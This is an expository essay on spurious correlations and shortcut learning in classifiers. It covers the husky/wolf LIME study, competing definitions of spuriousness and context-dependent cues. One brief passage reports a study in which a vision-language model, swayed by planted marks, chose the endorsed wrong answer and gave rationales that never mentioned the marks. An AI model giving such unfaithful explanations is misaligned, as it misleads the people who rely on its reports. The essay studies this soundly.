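# Telling legitimate use of context from spurious shortcuts with model explanations

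## The question an explanation leaves open

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "wolf" or "pneumonia". A learning algorithm finds the rule that connects the two by adjusting the program until its answers match a set of pictures that people have already labelled (the training data). The rule is stored as thousands or millions of numbers that mean little to a reader, so researchers have built methods that produce descriptions, called explanations, of what in a picture led to the answer. Sometimes an explanation shows that a classifier bases its answer on the surroundings of the object it is supposed to judge. The best-known case is a classifier that separated wolves from huskies by detecting snow.

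Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately built that classifier to be bad. They hand-picked twenty training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier was a weighted sum over the output of an early layer of Google's Inception network, and early layers capture little beyond colours and edges. On sixty further photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

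The experiment tested whether people would notice. The participants were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers, eight of which were right. The two mistakes were on photographs of a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. The students said whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same ten photographs with explanations and answered the same questions again.

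The explanations came from LIME, the method the paper introduced. LIME divides a picture into patches of similar pixels, greys out random sets of them and records the classifier's output for each altered version. It then fits a weighted sum to those outputs, counting the versions closest to the original most heavily, which gives each patch a number for its contribution. For the husky that the classifier had labelled a wolf, the patches that contributed most showed snow.

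Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier; afterwards, 3 did. The number who named snow or the background as a likely feature rose from 12 to 25. The sample is small, and Ribeiro and colleagues describe no comparison group that took a second look without explanations, so the second look alone may account for some of the change. Since 25 of the 27 students named the snow or background and 3 trusted the classifier, at least one student did both. That student may have been careless, but could also have defended the choice, since knowing that a classifier uses snow doesn't establish that it shouldn't.

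Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately chose wolf images with snow in them, so they knew before generating any explanations that the link between wolves and snow was an artifact of their selection. Later writers tend to retell the study as a discovery. *The Pitfalls of Benchmarking in Algorithm Selection* (2025), for example, describes a "Husky vs. Wolf" dataset in which explanation techniques revealed an unnoticed surplus of snowy wolves. An auditor, someone who checks a model that other people trained, usually doesn't know in advance whether such a link is an artifact of how the data were selected.

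### Why snow counts as a mistake

A person might also expect a wolf in snow, since wolves live across Alaska and the Yukon. But huskies are sled dogs of the polar regions, so outside those twenty photographs, snow may do little to distinguish the two.

*Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) makes the usual argument against relying on the background. Its example is a classifier that distinguished two sled-dog breeds, the Alaskan malamute and the Siberian husky, partly by grass and the heads of people nearby. A dog's breed does not depend on whether it stands on grass or snow, so a classifier that uses the ground is biased.

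That seems right about the dogs, but as a general rule it would count too many cues as spurious. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, measured which concepts mattered to two widely used image networks. They found that Siberian huskies mattered to the label "dogsled" and counted this as a confirmation of common sense, along with red for fire engines. Yet a dogsled is still a dogsled with malamutes or with no dogs at all. *SpurLens* (2025), a search for misleading cues in language models that also take images, lists snow among the spurious features for dogsleds. One paper therefore treats dogs as a sensible cue and the other treats snow as a spurious one, although neither is part of the sled.

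Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, observe that computer-vision researchers commonly treat the foreground as relevant and the background as irrelevant, for example when classifying huskies and wolves. They trace such judgements to what a developer wants from the task, and find that researchers apply at least four different standards. The reason snow is a bad cue must therefore lie in how the photographs were collected and what the classifier is for.

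### How a cue comes to go with a label

A cue is any feature of the input that a model could use to predict the label. In a photo of an animal, snow is a contextual cue because it lies outside the animal.

According to Bell and Wang, developers have in mind a function that gives every picture its correct label, but they cannot write it down. The algorithm looks for a function that fits the training data, and infinitely many do. A rule about ears and muzzles and a rule about white ground both label all twenty of the hand-picked photographs correctly. Ordinary training lowers the average error regardless of which cue the model uses, so when two cues work equally well, the model tends to learn the easier one, as Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in their survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*.

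Cue and label can go together by chance, because one causes the other, or because a third variable, called a confounder, affects both. Bell and Wang illustrate the last case with the moon, whose phase drives both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night, so the two vary together although neither affects the other. (Some authors use "confounder" for the misleading cue itself, among them Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*.) In ordinary wildlife photographs, an obvious candidate is the place where the photographer works, which affects both the animals she meets and the ground they stand on. In the husky study, the pairing came from the choice of which pictures to keep, without any confounder. This is an extreme form of the selection bias that Ye and colleagues name as a frequent source of such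 correlations.

This does no harm while new pictures resemble the old ones. Problems arise under distribution shift, when the data a model is used on differ from its training data. In the standard example, which Bell and Wang retell, a classifier trained on pictures of cows in pastures and camels in deserts tends to label a cow on sand as a camel. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails the intended task under other conditions.

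In a separate text experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues measured how large the damage can be. They trained a classifier to separate newsgroup messages about atheism from messages about Christianity. The word "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject, appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The classifier was right on 94.0% of unseen messages from the same collection, but on only 57.3% of web pages about the two subjects, not far above chance. Retraining it without many of the words that do not generalise lowered its accuracy on the messages to 88.6% and raised it on the web pages to 69.0%.

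Anyone choosing between the two by the usual test would have picked the worse one. Delzer and Bender explain that test data often contain the same accidental correlations as the training data, so a model that relies on a shortcut keeps scoring well until it is deployed. Explanations appeal to auditors largely because they might expose the shortcut before then.

### What an auditor may have in hand

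A heat map marks the regions of a picture that most influenced the output, and LIME's highlighted patches are a coarse heat map. The viewer still has to work out what in those regions mattered, which in the husky's case could be the snow or just its brightness.

A concept score starts from a human idea, such as stripes. In the method of Kim and colleagues, the auditor collects pictures with and without stripes and finds the direction in the network's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) that separates the two sets. The score is the share of zebra pictures for which a small step in that direction raises the output for "zebra".

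A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites those activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one picture. People or language models can then try to name each feature from the pictures that activate it most. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) obtained features for anatomy, scan type and patient demographics from models that process CT and MRI images. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) suppressed single features to see whether the output changed.

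A counterfactual image is an altered copy of the original that shows what minimal change would flip the prediction, as Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues put it in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026). A second model usually generates the change, and *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) objects that this uses one black box to explain another.

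A written rationale is a justification in ordinary language that a model generates along with its answer. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) took 50 pictures of coloured polygons that the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered correctly and added marks endorsing a wrong option. In 40 of the 50, the model then picked the endorsed option and gave a rationale that never mentioned the marks.

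### Three questions about one cue

These explanations differ in how accurately they describe the model, but Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even an entirely accurate one would not separate good cues from bad. Their example is a set of networks that detected a respiratory infection from chest X-rays. Heat maps highlighted both areas of the lung and laterality markers, the labels that mark left and right, and nothing in the maps distinguished the two kinds of cue. Telling them apart required outside knowledge of what radiologists examine and of the fact that the positive and negative films came from different sources.

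Oh and Jin argue that a model's continued accuracy does not justify trust in its features, because a validation result records only predictions. If a genuine sign and a stand-in for it always occur together, a model that uses either one will make the same predictions. Finding out which one it uses requires a case where one appears without the other, such as a wolf on grass, and someone has to know enough about wolves and photographs to look for it.

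So an auditor who finds snow in an explanation still has three things to settle:

1. Does the model rely on the cue? It does if the output changes when only the cue changes, so the direct test is to alter the snow and leave the animal alone. Finding information about snow inside the model is not enough, because a model can encode a cue, in the sense that the cue is readable from its activations, without using it. Concept scores were an attempt to close that gap, according to *ICON decomposition* (2026), which finds them unstable in practice.
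2. Why does the cue go with the label? The answer lies in the history of the data: who took the photographs, where, and who decided which ones to keep.
3. Should a model with this use rely on it? That depends on the conditions the model will meet and on what its errors cost.

In the husky study, the explanation shows that the classifier uses snow to identify wolves. Snow predicts the label in the training data because the three researchers chose the photos that way. It is not a suitable cue, at least for anyone who wants to recognise wolves in general. Whether the model uses a cue, whether the cue predicts the label in the training data, and whether it suits the intended task are separate questions, and the answer to any one can change while the other two stay the same.

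A different algorithm trained on the same twenty photographs might have relied on ears and muzzles. Snow would still be correlated with the label "wolf" for the same reason as before, and it would be just as poor a guide. But painting the snow green would not change the output, and the model would not need repair.

If the photographs had instead come unselected from a northern park where photographers meet wolves mainly in winter, the classifier would rely on snow just as much and would still be no use to an animal shelter in a snowy town. But the pairing of wolves with snow would come from place and season. It would probably hold in that park next winter and might disappear a few hundred kilometres south, whereas there was no reason to expect the hand-picked pairing to hold anywhere outside the set.

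The third answer changes with the user. A picture editor could use the original classifier unchanged to sort the rest of an archive assembled by the same rule (snow with every wolf, none with any husky) and make few mistakes. A more realistic user is a ranger in the northern park, trying to identify a blurred shape that a fixed camera recorded at dusk. Snow on the ground makes a wolf more likely there, and an experienced ranger would take it into account too. But the ranger should worry about a husky that gets loose in January, because the snow in its picture counts towards the wrong answer. That picture matters most if the camera is there to help decide when to scare wolves off or shoot them.

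## What makes a correlation spurious

Statisticians call a correlation between two variables spurious when neither variable causes the other and the link comes from chance or a confounder. *Correlations Genuine and Spurious in Pearson and Yule* (Aldrich, 1995) traces this distinction through the work of two founders of modern statistics. Bell and Wang describe a popular test of causation, manipulation, by which drought causes poor harvests if ending a drought would improve the harvest.

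By that test, the correlation between the tides and the brightness of the night is spurious, because the moon drives both and damming the tide would not change the brightness. But the correlation will last as long as the moon does, and Bell and Wang note that a model could predict the tides fairly well from the peak brightness at night. They also show a correlation between the moon's phase and air quality that came from sampling error and disappeared in a new sample. Both correlations are spurious under the statistical definition, but only the first is useful for prediction.

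Defining spurious cues as non-causal ones is also difficult for photographs, because an animal's species causes part of what the photograph shows, and nothing in the photograph causes the species. Painting out the snow behind a wolf does not turn the wolf into a husky, so the snow is a non-causal cue. But the wolf's muzzle is non-causal too, since painting a husky's muzzle over it would not change the species either.

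### When the disease causes the image

The same holds for much of medical diagnosis. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) test the direction of causation by asking whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image before it was labelled. Suppose the images are photographs of skin lesions and the labels come from biopsies. Editing a photograph would not change the biopsy result, so the image does not cause the label. The cancer causes the lesion's appearance, so a model that predicts the biopsy result from the photograph infers a cause from its effect.

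Suppose instead that a dermatologist looked at the lesion and labeled it "benign", "suspicious" or "malignant". Editing the image could change the dermatologist's choice, so here the image does cause the label. Labels taken from radiology reports are harder to classify because, as Castro and colleagues point out, the radiologist may have known the results of blood tests as well as what the image showed.

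A causal link between a cue and the disease is not enough to show that the cue is genuine. If genuine cues had to cause the label, every visible sign of melanoma would be spurious whenever the label came from a biopsy. Accepting effects of the disease as well as causes would include the signs a doctor looks for, but it would also include treatment, which patients receive because they are ill.

*MedQA-MM* (2026), a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about medical images, covers this case in its checking instructions. Under these instructions, a visible treatment can be part of the expected reasoning and is not a shortcut merely because it is causally related to the answer. It counts as at least a borderline shortcut if the wrong options are so weak that the device alone singles out the only answer about a treated patient. The causal link between disease and device is the same in both cases,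 but in the second the device lets a model skip more of the intended reasoning.

Labels that people assign by looking at an image create the opposite problem. If a dermatologist tends to label darker photographs "suspicious", darkness causes the label and would pass the causal test, even though a photograph's exposure has nothing to do with the skin. Castro and colleagues make a related point about radiologists who outline brain tumours by hand. A model trained on the outlines learns to reproduce the radiologists' way of drawing them, which may differ from the true anatomy.

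### Four standards in use

Machine-learning researchers rarely use the causal definition. Bell and Wang searched a database of research papers for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and kept open-access papers with at least one citation. They read 65 papers closely to find out why the authors objected to the correlations they called spurious, sorted the reasons into categories, and applied those categories to 222 more papers. Only 12 of the 287 papers relied on causation. The others used one or more of four other standards, or gave no definition.

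| Standard | A cue is spurious if | Papers (of 287) |
|---|---|---|
| Generalizability | its link with the label fails on new data | 126 (44%) |
| Relevance | it has no bearing on the task | 104 (36%) |
| Harmfulness | using it does social or ethical harm | 80 (28%) |
| Human-likeness | a person doing the task would not use it | 53 (18%) |
| Causation | it has no causal link with the label | 12 (4%) |

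The shares add up to more than 100% because a paper can appeal to several standards. Ye and colleagues, for example, begin their survey's definition with the statistical meaning, then add relevance and generalizability. They describe spurious features as "non-essential", naming backgrounds, textures and secondary objects, and explain that the link between such features and the label tends to change when the data change. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that the field still has not settled on one formal definition. One of the competing interpretations it lists counts a feature as a shortcut if it is brittle, meaning that small deliberate changes to the input can defeat it.

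The choice of standard often makes no difference. For example, a metal token that let a pneumonia model tell hospitals apart is open to criticism under all four standards. The choice matters when a cue passes one standard and fails another.

Flowers are such a cue in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, where they often appear in photographs of insects. Bell and Wang cite a study that called them spurious because a flower is not part of an insect, which is correct by the standard of relevance. But insects visit flowers in most places where both live, so the correlation may well generalise, and a flower could help a model recognise a bee that appears only as a blurred speck.

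Relevance is a problematic criterion because it depends on the list of labels. Bell and Wang discuss an ImageNet photograph of a person holding up a fish, labeled "tench" after the fish. The thousand available labels include "scuba diver" and "sturgeon" but neither "angler" nor "person", so only the fish counts as relevant. Adding "angler" to the list would make the person relevant too, even though the photograph would be the same.

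Generalizability and harmfulness conflict in toxic comment detection. Minorities receive much online abuse, so comments that mention them are more likely to be toxic. Bell and Wang describe this correlation as true and stable, and it would probably hold in new data. But a detector that relies on it will also penalise harmless comments. Bell and Wang cite a study in which such systems often rated neutral words like "gay" and "lesbian" as highly toxic, which could lead a platform to remove ordinary posts by the people it meant to protect.

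Generalisability is also a usable standard only once someone specifies the places and conditions in which the model has to work, which researchers rarely do. Every cue fails on some possible dataset, so if a cue had to generalise everywhere, all cues would be spurious. Researchers tend to ask for robustness to "natural" shifts or "real-world" conditions, but a correlation that holds in the next city may fail on the next continent.

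Judging models by how closely they resemble human reasoning would count against a model that learned to predict knee pain from X-rays. According to *Assessing Pain Research*, a review of methods for studying pain, the model found non-standard patterns in the knee and predicted patients' own reports of pain 61% better than traditional measures. It also accounted for racial disparities in pain at five times the previous rate. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* adds that Pierson and colleagues developed the model specifically to remedy health disparities. Radiologists did not use the patterns the model found in their standard measures, so making it imitate them would have removed the benefit.

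Bell and Wang raise the same objection more generally, noting that many developers of diagnostic systems hope to do better than doctors and some want to avoid doctors' biases. It is also unclear which people a model should resemble. Research on human vision draws mostly on participants from Western, educated and rich societies, and some of its central findings change substantially elsewhere. Still, a cue that no radiologist recognises deserves a closer look, because it might be a discovery or an artifact. The knee model's accuracy does not establish what its patterns were.

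In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, women make up 95% of the people with blond hair, and models trained to recognise hair colour tend to use gender as a cue. This is clearly a mistake by the standard of relevance. The standard of harmfulness is harder to apply here because the answer depends on what counts as harm. Some developers rule out any use of a protected attribute such as gender, while Bell and Wang think this correlation is unlikely to do much harm to how people are represented.

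Deciding what counts as harm can also mean deciding how a model should depict the world. Most nurses are women and most heads of large American companies are men, so an image generator that draws every nurse as a woman and every chief executive as a man exaggerates a real pattern. Critics could still fairly object that it reinforces a stereotype, and more data about the workforce would not settle whether the pictures should match the workforce.

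### Necessary and sufficient cues

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) replaces the word "spurious" with two probabilities. Its main examples come from natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence implies another (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). In common datasets for this task, the word "not" often goes with the contradiction label.

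Write $W$ for one word of the text, $R$ for the rest of it and $Y$ for the correct label. $Y(W = w)$ is the label the example would have had if someone had set that word to $w$ and left the rest alone. The probability of necessity, PN, is the chance that replacing the word would change the label:

$$PN = P(Y(W \neq w) \neq y \mid W = w, R = r, Y = y)$$

The probability of sufficiency, PS, applies to an example that lacks the word and has a different label. It is the chance that putting the word in would produce the label $y$:

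$$PS = P(Y(W = w) = y \mid W \neq w, R = r, Y \neq y)$$

One of their examples has the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time", the hypothesis "The differential will not grow" and the label contradiction. The PN of "not" is the probability that the label changes when a random word that fits replaces "not". If the only candidates were "soon", "probably", "also" and "never", all equally likely, PN would be 3/4, because every word except "never" removes the contradiction.

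To find the PS, we can replace "soon" with "not" in "The differential will soon grow". The new sentence contradicts the premise, and it would do so even if the original word were "probably" or "also" instead of "soon", so PS is 1 for this sentence. PS is much lower in other sentences. With the premise "A man is sleeping on a bench" and the hypothesis "The man is probably tall", PS is 0, because the premise gives no information about the man's height and replacing "probably" with "not" leaves the label neutral.

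Joshi and colleagues average both probabilities over contexts. The word "not" then has a high PN and a low PS: a reader usually needs it to find the label but can't find the label from it alone. The name of a film or director in a review has a PN and a PS near zero, since replacing "Titanic" with another title normally leaves the reviewer's opinion as it was. (They mention an exception, a review that praises some other film by comparing it to *Titanic*.)

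To estimate PN, they had a language model replace features in 20 randomly chosen examples, then labelled the results themselves. The estimates were 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap between the two sentences and 0 for punctuation. Twenty examples are too few to rank negation above overlap, but both are far above punctuation.

The difference affects how a developer should treat a cue. Joshi and colleagues trained a language model on MNLI, a large set of sentence pairs, and then removed information about one feature from its activations step by step. When the feature was a pair of exclamation marks they had planted in the data, removing it had no significant effect on the model's accuracy. When it was word overlap, accuracy dropped sharply on pairs that shared many words without one sentence implying the other. The model needed information about the overlap to interpret the rest of the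 sentence.

Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a feature as $1 - PS$ and call a feature spurious if this is above zero. A feature is therefore non-spurious only if it is sufficient in every context. They admit that this may be too strict for language, because context can arguably alter the effect of any feature, which would make all features spurious. They suggest treating a feature as non-spurious in practice if its PS is high, but they set no threshold.

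If nearly every feature is spurious, the label "spurious" has little use. The admission matters less for the two probabilities, since PN still separates the cues a model should ignore from those it should combine with others. Measuring PN is laborious because a person has to check the altered examples.

A bigger obstacle to using these definitions in medicine is that Joshi and colleagues assume the text determines the label. If a laboratory test supplies the pneumonia label for a chest X-ray, erasing a white patch from the lung in the image leaves the label unchanged. PN and PS are then zero for the patch, as they are for the letter that marks the patient's left side. When the label causes the input, Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, suggests reversing the test by changing the label and checking whether the feature changes. This distinguishes the patch from the letter,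 because only the patch would disappear if the patient didn't have pneumonia.

### The dispute over single words

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) start *Competency Problems* from the conclusion that Joshi and colleagues later found too strict. They argue that in a task that requires understanding language, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. With two labels, knowing that a text contains a certain word should leave both labels equally likely. Even "amazing" should not count as evidence that a film review is positive, because a competent reader would check whether the word follows "not" or is sarcastic.

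Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is a useful cue if the goal is only to classify reviews accurately. They object to relying on it when the goal is to build or test a machine that understands how people express opinions. So their claim also depends on a judgement about what the model is for.

They also model how such correlations get into a dataset. In their model, a collector starts from a balanced supply of reviews but rejects a fraction $r$ of the negative ones that contain "amazing", drawing a new review each time. Positive reviews then make up $1/(2 - r)$ of the collected reviews with that word. Rejecting half of the negative ones raises this share from one half to two thirds, and gathering more reviews in the same way does not lower it. The husky study is the extreme case, $r = 1$, because the researchers kept no husky with snow behind it.

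Eisenstein replies that these correlations do not all have the same status. Suppose that "pizza" and "amazing" both correlate with positive opinions in a set of restaurant reviews, "pizza" because the reviewers happen to like it. It is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but hard to imagine any who use "amazing" as an insult. In the phrase "pizza was amazing", replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the opinion unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it.

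He then works out what Gardner and colleagues' condition would require in a very small language. Each sentence has a subject (pizza or sushi), a verb phrase that may be negated ("was" or "wasn't") and an adjective. For the subject to carry no information about the opinion, reviewers must praise pizza and sushi equally often. For the verb to carry none, negation must be equally common in praise and in complaints. For the adjective to carry none, exactly half of the sentences must be negated, so half of the satisfied customers would have to write something like "the pizza wasn't disappointing". A larger grammar would need more of these coincidences.

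Even in such a perfectly balanced set, where no single word predicts the label, changing "was" to "wasn't" would reverse the opinion and therefore the label. In an ordinary set of reviews, "pizza" can predict the label even though changing the word would leave the label the same. Eisenstein recommends concentrating on words of this second kind. Finding them takes knowledge of the subject, and he argues that any meaningful definition of spuriousness requires such knowledge.

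Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, criticise balancing as a remedy for spurious correlations. In a training set of four examples where "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative, each individual word appears equally often with each label, yet a model can still memorise the pairs and then fail on "not very good". Balancing the pairs as well would leave nothing in these examples to learn from. More generally, a dataset that balances every combination of words, up to the length of its longest text, contains no usable signal.

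Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that complete balance is desirable. People rely on defaults when a sentence leaves something out. When asked who the president of the United States is, a person normally names the current one, although that answer would be wrong in a conversation about 2019 or a television drama. Schwartz and Stanovsky regard the ability to use such defaults as central to understanding language. Yet a default that is usually right and sometimes wrong would be a spurious cue under the strict definitions.

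### Counterfactual invariance

Eisenstein's test of changing a word and watching the correct label has a counterpart for models. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start with something that an analyst thinks should not affect the prediction and call it $Z$. $X(z)$ is the input as it would have been if $Z$ had the value $z$ and everything else had stayed the same. A model $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if, for all values $z$ and $z'$,

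$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$$

If $Z$ is the type of scanner, an invariant model must give the same answer for a patient whichever scanner took the picture. Auditors usually can't check this directly because hospitals seldom image a patient on two scanners at the same time. Veitch and colleagues therefore work out what must be true of ordinary data if a model is invariant, which depends on the direction of causation.

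When the label causes the input, as a disease causes its signs in an X-ray, the condition is

$$f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$$

The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of", and the bar means "among cases with the same". Among patients who have the disease, the model's outputs must have the same distribution on both scanners, and likewise among patients who don't.

When the input causes the label, the condition can be stricter. Veitch and colleagues use the example of product reviews and the number of readers who vote them helpful. The text causes the votes, and the analyst wants the prediction to ignore whether the review is favourable. A hidden common cause, such as the type of product, may link favourable reviews with helpful votes. As long as nobody selected the reviews in a way that depended on both, the condition is

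$$f(X) \perp Z$$

The predictions must now have the same distribution for favourable and unfavourable reviews overall. If selection rather than a common cause created the link, and the link is what Veitch and colleagues call purely spurious, the distributions must again match among reviews with the same label. A link is purely spurious if, once $Z$ is known, the part of the text that $Z$ does not affect is enough to predict the label.

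Enforcing the wrong condition can make a good model less accurate. Suppose 40 of every 100 patients on one scanner have a disease, compared with 10 of every 100 on another. A perfect model reports 40 cases and 10 cases. It satisfies the condition for labels that cause the input, because its output for sick patients is the same on both scanners, and so is its output for healthy patients. It fails the other condition because it reports disease more often on the first scanner, and a developer who enforced that condition would force it to make mistakes.

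Veitch and colleagues tested this on Amazon clothing reviews. They altered the spelling of "the" and "a" so that it correlated with the review's score, then trained models with a penalty for violating one condition or the other. The score causes the text here, because reviewers write to explain their scores. With the matching penalty, changing the spelling flipped as few as 1.4% of predictions. The lowest rate with the mismatched penalty was 2.8%, and reaching it lowered accuracy. In another test, models predicted the product category from reviews with their original wording. The mismatched penalty made these models more sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives.

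Passing the test does not show that a model is invariant, as Veitch and colleagues acknowledge. Fawkes and Evans (2023) prove in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that passing guarantees nothing about how close to invariant the model is. For example, a model could detect a disease in 50 of 100 sick patients when they are scanned on one machine, and in the other 50 when they are scanned on another. It finds half of the cases on each scanner, but switching scanners would change its answer for every patient.

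Fawkes and Evans also show that full invariance may be too strict a requirement. When all the variables are discrete, as counts are, an invariant model can almost never use anything that $Z$ affects. If the scanner affects every part of the image, that leaves only models that give everyone the same answer. Even in less extreme cases, Veitch and colleagues find that invariance can make a model discard information that would have helped in every setting.

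Whether negation in the MNLI sentence pairs counts as spurious depends on the assumed causal direction. Veitch and colleagues treat negation as something that should not affect the prediction, while Joshi and colleagues treat it as necessary. Both can be right, because they consider different changes to the text. MNLI's writers were given a label and wrote a sentence to fit it, so Veitch and colleagues count the label as the cause. Keeping the label and avoiding negation might turn "will not grow" into "will shrink", and a good model should answer "contradiction" to both. Joshi and colleagues delete "not" and keep the other words, which changes the correct answer.

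For their version of the problem, Veitch and colleagues found that the matching penalty greatly raised worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the combination of label and cue where the model does worst, and only slightly lowered overall accuracy. But the mathematics applies only after someone has chosen $Z$. In their view, each analyst has to judge for the application at hand whether, for instance, a film's genre is a fair cue to a reviewer's opinion.

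### Which question each definition answers

Of these definitions, only counterfactual invariance tests whether a model relies on a cue. The independence conditions are a weaker substitute. If a model violates them, it relies on the cue, provided the analyst has the causal direction right, but a model can satisfy them and still rely on the cue.

The statistical definition explains only roughly why the cue correlates with the label, by classing the correlation as causal or not. Necessity and sufficiency also describe how the correct label depends on the cue, at least where people determine the label from the input. Gardner and colleagues' criterion detects that a word and a label are correlated but doesn't explain why.

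Relevance, human-likeness and harmfulness are standards for whether a model should rely on a cue, and applying each one requires deciding what the model is for. Judging generalizability requires that decision too, because someone has to specify the conditions in which the model will work. It also depends on why the cue correlates with the label, which is the best guide to whether the correlation will hold under those conditions.

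## Context that helps in some situations and misleads in others

A cue can be reliable in some situations and unreliable in others. Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Reliability*, give the example of a self-driving car measuring the speed of the car in the next lane. On an open road, the other car may slow down because it is about to turn left, and copying it would risk a rear-end collision. At a pedestrian crossing, the other car may be braking for someone the self-driving car can't detect, so the self-driving car should stop too.

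The neighbour's speed therefore can't go on a fixed list of either spurious or sound cues. Ghosal and colleagues think the same is true of backgrounds, which a model should normally ignore but are useful when the object is hidden or ambiguous.

They call this setting contextual reliability. By a "context" they mean a situation, such as being at a crossing, rather than the surroundings of an object in a picture. They want a model that works in every situation, including the rare ones, so training should make this quantity as small as possible:

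$$\max_{k,\,c}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{k,c}}\big[\ell(f(x;\theta),\,y)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ is the right answer, and $f(x;\theta)$ is the output of a model with parameters $\theta$. The loss $\ell$ measures how bad an output is, and $P_{k,c}$ is the distribution of cases from subgroup $k$ (such as traffic slowed by an accident) in situation $c$. The expression is the average loss in the combination of subgroup and situation that the model handles worst. The overall average loss could be low even if the model ignored neighbouring cars braking at crossings, because most driving happens elsewhere.

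### Why ignoring the cue everywhere fails

A common remedy for a spurious cue is to require counterfactual invariance, meaning that changing the cue alone doesn't change the model's output. A car that followed this rule would ignore its neighbour even at crossings, where that cue is useful. If every cue matters in some situation, there is no cue the model should always ignore, so the remedy amounts to ordinary training.

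Ghosal and colleagues work out the harm such context can do in an artificial problem with a common situation and a rare one. Each input has three parts. The part $x_1$ predicts the label equally well in both situations. The part $x_2$ predicts it very well in the common situation but points weakly towards the wrong label in the rare one. The part $x_3$ contains no information about the label but identifies the situation. The models are linear, so each part gets the same weight in both situations.

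A model trained in the ordinary way relies heavily on $x_2$, and if the rare situation is rare enough, the model does worse than guessing there. An invariant model uses only $x_1$, so it ignores the best cue in the common situation. Minimising the worst-case loss directly has the same result, because any weight on $x_2$ helps in one situation and hurts in the other. Training a separate model for each situation would solve the problem if data were unlimited, but with limited data, the model for the rare situation has few examples and can't use what the other model learned about $x_1$.

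A linear model gives $x_2$ the same weight in every situation. A neural network can vary this weight, but in simulations with limited data, networks trained on the worst-case loss still did worse than the method Ghosal and colleagues propose.

### Deciding first which cues count

Ghosal and colleagues propose a method with two stages. First, people mark which features matter in a small share of the training examples, and a model learns to predict those marks for other inputs. At a crossing, the marks would include the neighbour's speed. A second model then learns the task while the training procedure scrambles or blanks out every unmarked feature. Ghosal and colleagues argue that experts can more easily say which features matter in a given case than divide a whole dataset into situations.

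By their formal definition, a feature is non-spurious in a situation if the output of the best robust model for that situation depends on the feature. Nobody has that model in advance, so a person must first judge which features are spurious in a few examples. The method can then extend those judgements to many more.

They tested it on three tasks:

| Task | Measure | Ordinary training | Best alternative | Two-stage method |
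|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling water birds from land birds, with some birds blurred and cropped | Worst-group accuracy (higher is better) | 67% | 73% | 72.8% |
| Driving a simulated car up a hill with a faulty speed reading | Reward (closer to zero is better) | −194.0 | −170.4 | −139.5 |
| Predicting a self-driving car's path from real traffic data | Distance error (lower is better) | 0.817 | 0.801 | 0.774 |

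In the hill task, the right move depends on which way the car is rolling. The previous action is normally a misleading cue, but it reveals the direction when the speed reading is noisy. A model that always had the previous action scored −194.0 and one that never had it scored −170.4, where −200 means the car never reached the top. The two-stage method used the previous action selectively and scored clearly higher than both.

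The bird result is weaker than it looks. The two-stage method did save work, since it needed marks on only 10% of the training pictures, while the alternative that reached 73% needed a situation label for every one. But the score leaves out blurred birds on the "wrong" background, such as a water bird on land, because no model could identify them. The test pairs birds and backgrounds at random, so across all its blurred birds the background gives no information about the bird, and using it looks helpful only because the score excludes the cases where it fails.

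In the traffic task, people had marked which road users were relevant to the car's path, and the test deleted the rest. The lower error shows that the model depended less on irrelevant vehicles, but not whether it would stop when a neighbouring car brakes at a crossing.

### When people lean on the background

A keyboard in a poor photograph can be hard to recognise alone but easy to recognise on a desk in front of a monitor (Jamali, Davidsson and colleagues, 2025, *Context in object detection*). Psychologists have studied this effect for decades. Early experiments used line drawings and made people choose between given answers, but later researchers criticised this design and had difficulty replicating the effect (Markov and Võ, 2025, *Scene consistency enhances state representations of real-world objects*).

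Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019), in *Putting visual object recognition in context*, let people name objects by typing any word. They recruited 80 participants for each of ten experiments. In most of these, a participant saw a photograph for a fifth of a second and then named the object at a marked position. Some participants saw the whole photograph, and others saw only the small rectangle around the object.

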